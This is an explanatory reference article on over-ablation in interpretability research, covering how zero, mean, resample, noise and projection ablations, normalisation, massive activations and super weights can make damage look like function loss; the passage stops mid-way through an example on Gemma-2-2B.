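# Over-ablation in neural networks: telling damage from function when parts are removed

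## What is an ablation, and what can it show?

Over-ablation is the removal of so much from a trained neural network that the measured effect reflects general damage rather than the loss of the function under study. It is a problem in interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers in this field often use ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a trained network's internal signal while it runs to see how the output changes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, call this the simplest kind of intervention on a neural network, artificial or biological. If a researcher deletes a handful of neurons and a language model can no longer do sums, that is some reason to think those neurons were involved in sums, but a much weaker one if the model can no longer do anything else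 either.

Engineers also call it an ablation when they build or train a system from scratch without one of its components. That experiment differs from ablation in interpretability research, where researchers remove the component from a network that is already trained, because training can make up for a missing component.

### Activations, heads and directions

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. A neuron is the smallest unit of the network, and it computes a single activation from the numbers it receives.

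Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token position there is a running vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write one layer's work on it as

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

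where z(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is what the attention part of the layer adds, and m(l) is what the other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, adds. The attention part consists of several attention heads, each of which brings information from other token positions to the current one. The MLP works on one position at a time, and most of the neurons that researchers study in language models sit there. Because everything enters by addition, whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

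A vector of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) counts both a single neuron's activation and any linear combination of neurons as a direction. Researchers adopted directions partly because, as Millière and Buckner explain, one neuron often carries information about several concepts, and one concept is usually spread over many neurons. Any removable part can be called a "unit", whether it is a neuron, a head, a learned feature or a direction.

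### Five ways to remove a part

When a researcher removes part of a network, later layers still need a number in its place, so the researcher has to supply one, called the replacement value. Let a(x) be the activation of a unit on input x, and let h be the whole vector at one point of the residual stream.

| Ablation | What the researcher writes in | What survives of the original signal |
|---|---|---|
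| Zero | 0 | nothing |
| Mean | the average of a over many inputs | nothing particular to x |
| Resample | a(x′), the value on another input x′ drawn at random | nothing; information about x′ takes its place |
| Noise | a(x) + ε, where ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance σ² | less and less as σ² grows |
| Projection | h − (h·u)u, where u is a direction of length 1 | everything at right angles to u |

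For example, if h = (10, 5) and the direction u is (0.6, 0.8), the product h·u in the last formula is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10, which measures how far h extends along u. Subtracting 10 times u, or (6, 8), removes all of h's component along u and leaves the rest of h, (4, −3), unchanged.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish total ablations, where the replacement value carries no information about the input, from partial ones, where it may carry some. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total, while adding noise is partial because the result still includes the original value. They also note that practice varies greatly and that the field has no consensus on which method is best.

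For the result, the usual measure is a subtraction:

effect = performance of the intact model − performance of the ablated model

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measure performance by accuracy, so a model that drops from 90% to 60% correct shows an effect of 30 points. Li and Janson use a loss, which rises as predictions get worse, so they subtract the loss before the ablation from the loss after it. McGrath and colleagues use a finer measure, the raw score (or logit) that the model gives to the word it ranked first before the ablation. A logit can change a good deal before any answer changes, so two studies of the same ablation may report different effect sizes only because they use different measures.

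### From damage to function

Researchers ablate parts of a network to learn what those parts do. They reason that if removing a part destroys a behaviour, the behaviour needed that part. This argument draws support from interventionism, a view in the philosophy of science. In Millière and Buckner's summary, interventionism holds that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the system stays fixed. This gives ablation an advantage over probing, where a researcher trains a small separate classifier to recover some property (such as whether a noun is plural) from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

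A part may have been doing work even if removing it changes little, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair.

When removing part of a model destroys an ability, the loss reveals little about that ability if the removal harms everything else too. Suppose someone zeroes the output of every layer in a language model and finds that it can no longer translate French, but it also can't add, spell or finish a sentence. Translation did need those layers, but so did every other ability, so the result shows nothing specific to translation.

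The same mistake is harder to see with smaller removals. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then deleted the 20 neurons of its first hidden layer one at a time. Deleting neuron 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points from 94.6%. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and by around 30 on 6 and 8. A researcher who tested the damaged network only on fours could have mistaken neuron 12 for one specific to fours. Deleting neuron 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, with the loss concentrated on the digit 1, which is much stronger evidence for a role in recognising a particular digit. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring accuracy on the other digits as well.

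Li and Subramani ran this comparison on five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce some behaviour. They scored every component's contribution on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% for each example. The circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. On most tasks, zeroing the circuit did more damage than zeroing a random set of the same size and composition, so by the usual standard those circuits were necessary.

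Then they zeroed the circuits of the other tasks and measured the damage again. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, a task lost on average only 0.7 points more when its own circuit was removed than when another task's was. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. These figures come from one of their two scoring methods; the other gave 5.4 and 26.8. The gap measures specificity, the degree to which an ablation harms the function under study more than other functions, and the circuits of heads and blocks had almost none. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were entire MLP blocks. An MLP block probably contributes to many tasks, so finding that addition fails without one tells us little about addition.

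Li and Subramani note that the neuron circuits are also a much smaller fraction of the model, which complicates the comparison between the two kinds of circuit. The neuron circuits' better specificity may therefore come partly from a finer choice of parts and partly from removing less.

### Dose

The dose of an ablation is how much it removes. Researchers can increase it by removing more units. Morcos and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of units removed. Such a curve necessarily starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance, when nothing remains. Meyes and colleagues removed 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the filters (the pattern detectors of an image network) in each layer of a large image classifier. Larger removals generally did more harm, though how much more depended heavily on the layer. Researchers can also increase the dose by removing more directions. In iterative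 nullspace projection, which Millière and Buckner describe, the researcher trains a probe for some concept, projects out what the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats, removing more of the space each round.

An experimenter can also increase the dose by ablating the same units more strongly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives something. The experiment multiplies the output of a chosen set of attention heads by 1 − α, so α = 0 leaves them unchanged and α = 1 silences them. As α rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, the model's margin on the task falls from 2.583 to 2.502, 2.441, 2.398 and finally 2.357. In noise ablation, the variance σ² sets the strength instead.

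Strength is less obvious when the researcher writes in a fixed value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that even then the ablation sits somewhere on a continuous scale. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false and otherwise alike, and intervened on the one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the verdict. On their scale a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it the value it takes on the opposite statement, and 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two. For a written-in value v the dose is

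λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's value minus the original one. Some invented numbers show what follows. If a neuron stands at 6 on the true statement and at 2 on the false one, then m = 4 and Δ = −4. Writing in 4 gives a dose of 0, a clean removal of the difference. Writing in 0 gives a dose of −2, well past the value for the opposite answer. A researcher who zeroes this neuron has done something stronger than removing its signal, and a different pair of statements would have received a different dose from the very same zero. The scale exists only where inputs come in matched pairs, which limits its use, but the point about fixed values does not depend on the pairing.

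Finally, a dose can grow by covering more layers and token positions. Projecting one direction out of the residual stream at one layer and one token is one edit. Doing so at every layer and token in a 32-layer model reading 100 tokens is 3,200 edits. Researchers have a fair reason to edit this broadly, since every layer adds to the stream and a later layer can restore what an earlier edit removed. But each additional edit may also disturb something else.

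An ablation regime specifies which parts are ablated, how many, how strongly, at which layers and positions, and what replaces them. Over-ablation is a property of both the regime and the function under study. The term is descriptive, not an established technical one, and there is no agreed threshold for where over-ablation begins. A threshold based on the number of units removed would be hard to defend. Removing one neuron out of 20 lowered the accuracy of Meyes and colleagues' digit network by nearly half, while Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that deleting any single unit in the layers they tested of a much larger image network lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%. A threshold based on lost accuracy would not work as a universal rule either, because accuracy may also fall a lot when a network really has lost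 one important ability.

### History

The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage brain tissue in a controlled way, or study existing injuries, and infer what the tissue did from what the animal or patient can no longer do. Meyes and colleagues present their work as an application of this tradition, which continues in recent research. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages a language model's weights and examines the text it generates. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares two kinds of lesion, one that sets a unit's output to zero and one that replaces its weights with random numbers. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into the field from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition.

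In the 1980s, researchers usually disabled nodes at random, with no theory about what any of them did. According to Millière and Buckner, the aim was to establish general properties of networks. The best known of these was graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually as damage accumulates, much as it does in brains. One system they cite as an example is NETtalk, which learned to turn English text into speech. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* describes its memory for pronunciations as shared among many processing units, which would explain why losing a few of them did limited harm. Graceful degradation is useful in a machine that needs to be robust, but it complicates ablations, because a gradual decline makes it hard to tell when the removal has gone too far.

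In 2018, Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind ran deletion experiments that later ablation papers often return to. They removed units from three image classifiers of increasing size by fixing the units' activations at zero. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels broke down after fewer deletions than networks trained on the true labels. The researchers also compared 200 networks trained on the same images with no labels shuffled, and the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

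They also found that units that are easy to interpret, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than confusing ones, as Morcos and Barrett (2018) explain for a general audience in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*. They gave each unit a selectivity score, (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is its average activity on its favourite class of image and μ₂ is its average activity on all the rest. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. In the smallest network, the correlation between selectivity and the damage caused by deletion was 0.095, close to zero. In the middle-sized network it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less harm, mainly in the early layers.

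Zhou and colleagues replied within months, showing that a unit's apparent importance depends on what is measured. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they deleted a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, which agrees with the DeepMind result, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Across units, selectivity predicted the worst loss of accuracy in any one class well, but the overall loss poorly. As Zhou and colleagues say, the two papers are compatible. Morcos and colleagues had measured how much each unit mattered to the task as a whole, and a large drop in one class barely changes an average over 365 classes.

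## How can removing a part cause effects unrelated to that part's job?

After an ablation, later layers compute with the value that replaced the removed part's output. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm that can follow. Deletion is the loss of information that the part carried about the input. Spoofing is harm caused by the replacement value itself. That value can lead the network to process one input as if it were another, or it can conflict with the information in the remaining parts and put the network in an off-distribution state, meaning one unlike any it produces on ordinary inputs. Training never shaped how later layers behave in such a state, so abilities unrelated to the removed part may also fail.

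### A part with two uses

Suppose a part outputs 10 + s, where the signal s is either +1 or −1. One later unit recovers s by subtracting 10. Another doesn't use s and only requires the output to exceed 5.

| Value written in | What the first unit computes | The second unit |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | +1 or −1, correctly | works |
| 0 | −10 on every input | fails |
| 10, the mean | 0 on every input | works |
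| 9 or 11, taken from a random input | +1 or −1, wrong half the time | works |

Zeroing the part breaks both units. A researcher who saw the second unit's behaviour disappear might wrongly conclude that the behaviour depended on s. Replacing the part's output with its mean removes the signal s without affecting the second unit.

Zeroing also fails to remove the signal properly. The first unit now computes −10, ten times the usual signal for s = −1. This is an extreme case of the overshoot that Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale measures.

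### The optimised constant

In a real network, we don't know in advance which constant can safely replace a part's output, so Li and Janson propose searching for it. They first ask how well the model could have done on a task without that part. Every total ablation removes all of the part's information about the input, so the missing information cannot explain why two such ablations produce different losses. They therefore choose the ablation with the lowest loss.

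Write M(x) for the intact model's output on input x, M(x, a) for its output with the part fixed at the value a, and L for a loss that measures how far apart two outputs are. A total ablation is one whose replacement value is statistically independent of x. Optimal ablation uses the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's inputs

No other total ablation can have a lower average loss. If a method picks its replacement without regard to x, its average loss is a weighted average of the losses of the constants it picks, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those losses. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train networks.

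They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They argue that any effect above the optimal one is spoofing, which would make spoofing about 89% of the median component's effect under zero ablation.

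Zeroing inflates the apparent importance of some components more than others, so researchers can't rely on it to rank them. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, and so disturbs little besides the names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Some components therefore look important under zeroing mainly because a zero there disrupts the rest of the network.

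The same problem affects the study of circuits, where researchers keep a small set of connections and ablate all the others. With 1,000 connections kept, ablating the rest with optimised constants gave a loss 88% lower than resampling them and 62% lower than using their means. It also narrowed the gap between algorithmically found circuits and one that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for the names task. Under the other methods, search algorithms found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than the manual circuit, which made it seem that the manual analysis had missed most of the mechanism. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson suggest that much of the manual circuit's apparent shortfall may have come from the ablated components rather than the circuit itself.

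Noise can blur a result in a similar way. Causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores a fact, scrambles the subject of a sentence ("The Eiffel Tower") and then restores one component's original activation to see how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Li and Janson ran it on GPT-2 XL, a larger model, first with the usual random noise and then with an optimised constant in place of the subject. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% with noise and 42.6% with the constant. In the middle layers, 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The constant shows a sharper contrast between layers, but this doesn't prove that its result is right, because nobody knows where the facts are actually stored.

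Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because every value the part could take may carry some information to the later layers. It also can't detect a contribution that is the same on every input of the task. In the toy example, it leaves in place the constant 10 that keeps the second unit working. That is the right result for measuring what the part conveys about the input, but it underestimates how much the network depends on having the part at all.

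### Normalisation rescales what remains

In most transformers, the attention part and the MLP of each layer take a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. A normalisation layer makes this copy by dividing every number in the residual stream vector by a measure of the vector's overall size. One common version uses the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average of the squared numbers. Another version first subtracts the average of the numbers. The layer then multiplies the number at each position by a scale learned in training, which the example here ignores.

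Suppose a stream has only four numbers, (8, 4, 4, 2). Their squares add up to 100, so the average square is 25 and the RMS is 5. The next layer receives each number divided by the RMS, which gives (1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4). Removing the 8 leaves (0, 4, 4, 2), whose squares add up to 36. The RMS falls to 3, and the next layer receives (0, 1.33, 1.33, 0.67). The ablation changed only one number in the stream, but the other three are each two-thirds larger when they reach the next layer. A later unit that responds whenever the second number it receives exceeds 1 was inactive before the removal and is active after it.

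More generally, if the removed part holds a share p of the vector's squared length, and is at right angles to the rest, normalisation multiplies the rest by

1 / √(1 − p)

Removing 1% of the squared length magnifies everything else by about half a percent, which hardly matters. In the example, p was 64% and the factor was 1.67. The factor grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Replacing the part's output with its mean avoids most of this magnification, because the mean often accounts for much of the output's size, and keeping it roughly preserves the vector's length.

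### A few enormous numbers

Some language models have activations for which p is very close to 1. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that many models have a few activations far larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer's output. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produced around 40,000 activations in one layer's output, and at most four of them were massive. The largest was around 10,000 times the median.

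These activations barely depend on the text. They occur in two fixed dimensions of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. As in the toy example, the activations in this real model consist of a large constant plus a small variable part.

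Sun and colleagues then made each of the two replacements from that example once, in the layer where the massive activations first appear. They measured the model's accuracy on five question-answering tasks and its perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text worse. A perplexity of 5.47 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

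| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The network needs these few values to be present but uses almost none of their variation from text to text.

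Normalisation and attention probably both contribute to the collapse. In a vector with one entry of 2,500 and 4,095 entries of 0.5, the small entries together have a length of about 32. If the large entry is zeroed, the small ones come out of the next normalisation layer about 78 times larger than they otherwise would. (The numbers are invented, but LLaMA2-7B's vectors do have 4,096 entries.) As for attention, Sun and colleagues found that after the massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them, which researchers call attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes a direct test on LLaMA3 8B that cancels only what the first layer's MLP adds at the marker that opens a sequence. After this change, no attention sink formed in any layer.

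The position of these values can also depend on how the researcher formats the prompt. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the opening marker if there is one, and at the first full stop if the text begins with an ordinary word. The same ablation at the first token could therefore be harmless in one study and very damaging in another. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge at one layer, and that the token carrying them then stays in much the same state across later layers, whatever the input. Loosening that consistency slightly improved performance on several tasks, so the activations can tolerate some kinds of interference.

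### Super weights

In several models, a massive activation comes largely from a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of Llama-7B's billions of weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead kept that weight and zeroed 7,000 other very large ones, some of them larger, accuracy was 69.22% and perplexity was 6.08.

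The weight is in the matrix that produces the output of an early MLP. Each number in that output is a sum of neuron activations, each multiplied by a weight. If one activation and its weight are both far larger than usual, their product dominates the sum, and the output contains one huge value. The residual stream then carries that value through the rest of the network. In Llama-7B, removing the weight shrank the value by 75%.

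Zeroing a neuron also zeroes every product that includes its output. In Llama-7B, the super weight multiplies the output of neuron 7003 in the MLP of layer 2, so an ablation that included this neuron would presumably wreck the model, whatever other neurons were in the set. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar effect in two models that process both images and text. Masking a selected set of neurons in the same type of matrix raised perplexity at least a thousandfold, though the number of neurons needed differed greatly between the models.

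Removing the super weight from Llama-7B shifts its predictions towards words and punctuation that carry little meaning. Yu and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is". The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight its first choice was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose tenfold. A researcher studying, say, knowledge of opposites would see the model stop predicting them, but it would also have stopped predicting nearly every other word that carries meaning.

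Yu and colleagues also removed the weight but put the huge activation back, which recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The rest of the damage must have reached the output another way, such as through the weight's smaller effects at other tokens.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, later confirmed the basic result by zeroing known super weights in five models. Perplexity rose sharply in each. In five more models they zeroed the two largest weights in the same type of matrix and saw no measurable change. One of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has larger top weights than OLMo-1B, which does collapse when its super weights are zeroed, so size alone doesn't identify a super weight. They also conclude that not every model has super weights, but the evidence for this is weaker because they searched the second five models by size,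 whereas Yu and colleagues had searched for spikes in the activations. A search by size could have missed the weights that matter.

Mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs called experts in each layer and send each token to only a few of them, may be less fragile. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) describes zeroing candidate super weights in several such models. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text. Its super weights were in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as "super experts". These are a very small group with an outsized role in the model's computation. Wesel suggests that training the model to spread work evenly over the experts prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable, but did not test this.

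Multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of damage, so a researcher who used one as the only check on general ability could mistake a broken model for a mostly healthy one. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Qwen3-MoE also scored above chance on multiple-choice questions after losing its super weights, even though its written answers were strings of repeated symbols. A model can rank four fixed options fairly well even when it would never produce any of them.

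### How small shifts add up

An ablation that avoids every critical value can still do general damage through the sheer number of edits. Suppose a researcher makes 400 removals, and each one shifts the residual stream at some token by 2% of its length. How far the stream moves in total depends on the directions of the shifts. For shifts e₁ to eₙ,

‖e₁ + … + eₙ‖² = Σ ‖eᵢ‖² + Σ eᵢ·eⱼ

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different shifts. If the shifts are independent and have no preferred direction, the products in that sum are positive about as often as negative and roughly cancel. The total is then √400 × 2% = 40%. If all the shifts point the same way, the lengths simply add, and the total is 400 × 2% = 800%.

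The cosine of the angle between two shifts is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. Between these extremes, a very slight tendency to point the same way makes a large difference.

| Average cosine between two shifts | Total shift after 400 removals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 256% |
| 1 | 800% |

A cosine of 0.01 is an angle of 89.4 degrees, which would look like a right angle in any plot. It still more than doubles the total, because 400 shifts form 159,600 ordered pairs and each pair adds a little.

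Some ablations tend to produce aligned shifts. If a researcher projects the same direction out of the residual stream at every layer, all the edits lie along one line, and they add up when successive layers write the same way along it. Zeroing many units with non-zero average activations removes those averages, which produces the same combined shift on every input. With mean ablation, the shifts average to zero across inputs, but they may still align on a single input if the units respond to the same features of the text.

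Normalisation limits the effect of the accumulated shift because it fixes the length of the next layer's input, so only the direction can change. If the shift is at right angles to the original stream, a shift 40% as long as the stream turns the vector by about 22 degrees, and one 800% as long turns it by about 83 degrees, leaving almost nothing of the original direction. These angles are calculated for fixed shifts, but in a real network later layers react to the earlier edits and may dampen or amplify the shifts. Even a long shift may do no harm if the later layers are insensitive to its direction.

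### Harmless and harmful divergence

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined which shifts do harm. They studied interventions that swap or add activations, which are closely related to ablation, and asked how often these leave the network in a state it would never produce by itself. They call the distance between such a state and the natural ones divergence.

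Grant and colleagues first show that combining values from different natural states can produce an unnatural one. If the natural states of two neurons form a disc of radius r around the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, or about 41% farther out than the edge. They prove that the only convex shape for which this cannot happen is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Natural states rarely fill such a box, since neurons that respond to related things vary together. Resample ablation therefore carries this risk even though every value it inserts comes from a natural state.

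They then measured divergence for three common methods on language models with seven or eight billion weights. The first method adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks an activation vector into learned features and rebuilds the vector from them. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions hold a given variable and then swaps that variable between inputs. For each method, they computed the average distance the altered states would have to move to match a set of natural states. All three distances were larger than the distance between two sets of natural states, even though the autoencoder had only rebuilt its input. So when a researcher ablates a learned feature and passes the rebuilt vector on, part of the effect may come from the rebuilding.

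Divergence is harmless, in their account, if later computation cannot register it. When the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 changes nothing, because

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The set of all such v is the null space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to all the remaining layers together, and call a change behaviourally null if it leaves the final output the same on every input under study. Whether such a change is harmless also depends on what the researcher is claiming. Two intermediate layers might respond abnormally to v in ways that cancel before the output. That wouldn't matter to someone interested only in the network's output, but it would mislead someone describing what those layers do.

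The harmful kind, called pernicious, works through hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs of a given type but switch on under the intervention. A small network built to demonstrate this computes a score from three hidden units and outputs "A" whenever the score is positive. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B also has two. The third hidden unit outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 0 on all four natural states. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), on which the third unit outputs 0.5 while the other two stay at 0. The answer changes from B to A, as a researcher would predict, but through a unit that the network never uses to classify natural inputs as A.

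The same network shows that an average isn't always a safe replacement. The average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and all three hidden units output 0 for it. The score isn't positive, so the network doesn't classify this average as an A.

Suppose a network's output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, the sign of the output decides the answer, and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input. They always cancel on those inputs, so neither influences the answer. For the state (3, 3, −1, −1), the output is −1. Setting h₂ to zero makes the output +2, which changes the answer. A researcher would conclude from this ablation that h₂ matters, but the answer changed only because h₁ was no longer cancelled. Grant and colleagues, who use this example but swap the value instead of zeroing it, think perfect cancellation is unlikely in real networks. Partial cancellation would cause a weaker version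 of the same error.

Some harm appears only when the context changes. An extended version of the small network has a third answer, C, and a number from the context that pushes towards it. When that number is 0.7, the altered B state still gives A, so the intervention appears harmless. At 0.9, the altered state gives C, although none of the natural states would. Testing one kind of prompt can't rule out such hidden changes, and no study can test every context.

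Their remedy is to penalise divergence while the method is learning where to intervene. For each swap, they average natural states that already have the values the swap is meant to produce. Call this average c and the altered state ĥ. The training objective then includes the extra term

½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

which is small when ĥ is close to c and points the same way. Applied lightly to distributed alignment search on a seven-billion-weight model, the term reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. They also tested a modified version on artificial data with ten classes, where it cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions it found there also transferred better to classes it had not trained on. Across these runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in how well the directions transferred.

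Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay closed. They have no general method for telling the two kinds of divergence apart, but they offer an approximate check. A researcher finds the natural states nearest to the altered one, moves the altered state onto the flat surface that best fits them, and sees whether the output changes. The check needs no training, so researchers could also use it on an ordinary ablation.

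The penalty is harder to apply to plain ablation, which involves no learning about where to intervene. A researcher can still choose the replacement value. Grant and colleagues want one that produces a state resembling natural ones, while Li and Janson choose the constant that best preserves the output, whether or not the resulting state is natural. An optimised constant could in principle preserve the output through a hidden pathway, and the measured effect would then be small even though the network was working abnormally.

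## Does the result depend on what replaces the removed signal?

Most researchers replace the removed signal with zero, a mean or a value from another input, rather than searching for the best constant. This choice sometimes determines which parts look important, but in other experiments zeros and means give nearly the same results.

### What each value assumes

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into μ, its average over a reference set of inputs, and δ(x), its deviation from that average on input x. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

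The same split shows how far each replacement moves an activation. Let σ² be the average of δ(x)² over the reference set.

| Value written in | Average squared distance from the original | What a researcher has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | μ² + σ² | zero is a neutral value for this part |
| Mean | σ² | the reference inputs differ only in what the study is about |
| Resample | 2σ² | another input's signal is a fair stand-in |
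| A constant c | σ² + (μ − c)² | c is the part's resting value |

The factor of 2 for resampling arises because a(x) − a(x′) = δ(x) − δ(x′). The μ cancels, and two independent deviations each contribute σ². For the part in the earlier example that outputs 10 + s, the three distances are 101 for zero, 1 for the mean and 2 for resampling. If μ is close to 0, zero and mean ablation are almost the same operation. (A larger distance still doesn't always mean more harm.)

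The effect of mean ablation depends on which inputs are averaged. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that mean and resample ablation remove information that varies across the reference set and keep information that is constant. In the names task that Li and Janson used, a mean over similar sentences with other names keeps the information that a name comes next but removes the information about which name. A mean over ordinary web text would probably remove both.

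The result also depends on whether the mean is taken separately at each token position. Li and Subramani repeated their circuit experiments with a separate mean for each position, taken over altered prompts with different answers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* pools all positions of 96 prompts into one mean, which also erases whatever a head does only at particular positions. An unbalanced reference set biases the mean, so if the answer is "true" in nine-tenths of the prompts, the mean leans towards "true".

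Resampling replaces a part's output with one the part produced on a different input, which can favor the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One part outputs s, another outputs 0.6s, and the network answers with the sign of their sum. The intact network computes 1.6s and is always right. If the first part's output is replaced with its mean, 0, the sum is 0.6s and the network is still always right. If the replacement comes from a random input, it equals −s half the time. In those cases the sum is −0.4s and the network is wrong, so accuracy falls to 50%. If the researcher always takes the replacement from an input with the opposite answer, accuracy falls to zero.

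Both results are correct. Replacing the first part's signal with its mean shows that the network can work without that part's information, and resampling shows that false information from the first part can override the second part. A researcher who reports only the resampling result as the first part's "importance" will make the network look more dependent on that part than it is.

### When the answer changes

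An informal 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, shows how much the result can depend on what replaces the removed signal. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 12 and chose a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. The test inputs were 2,000 sequences in which a pair of tokens A B appeared, then A again, so that the model should predict B. Zeroing head 3 of that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%. Zeroing head 6, which mattered most for the copying task itself, cut it by only 12%. These results suggested that head 3 drove the feature.

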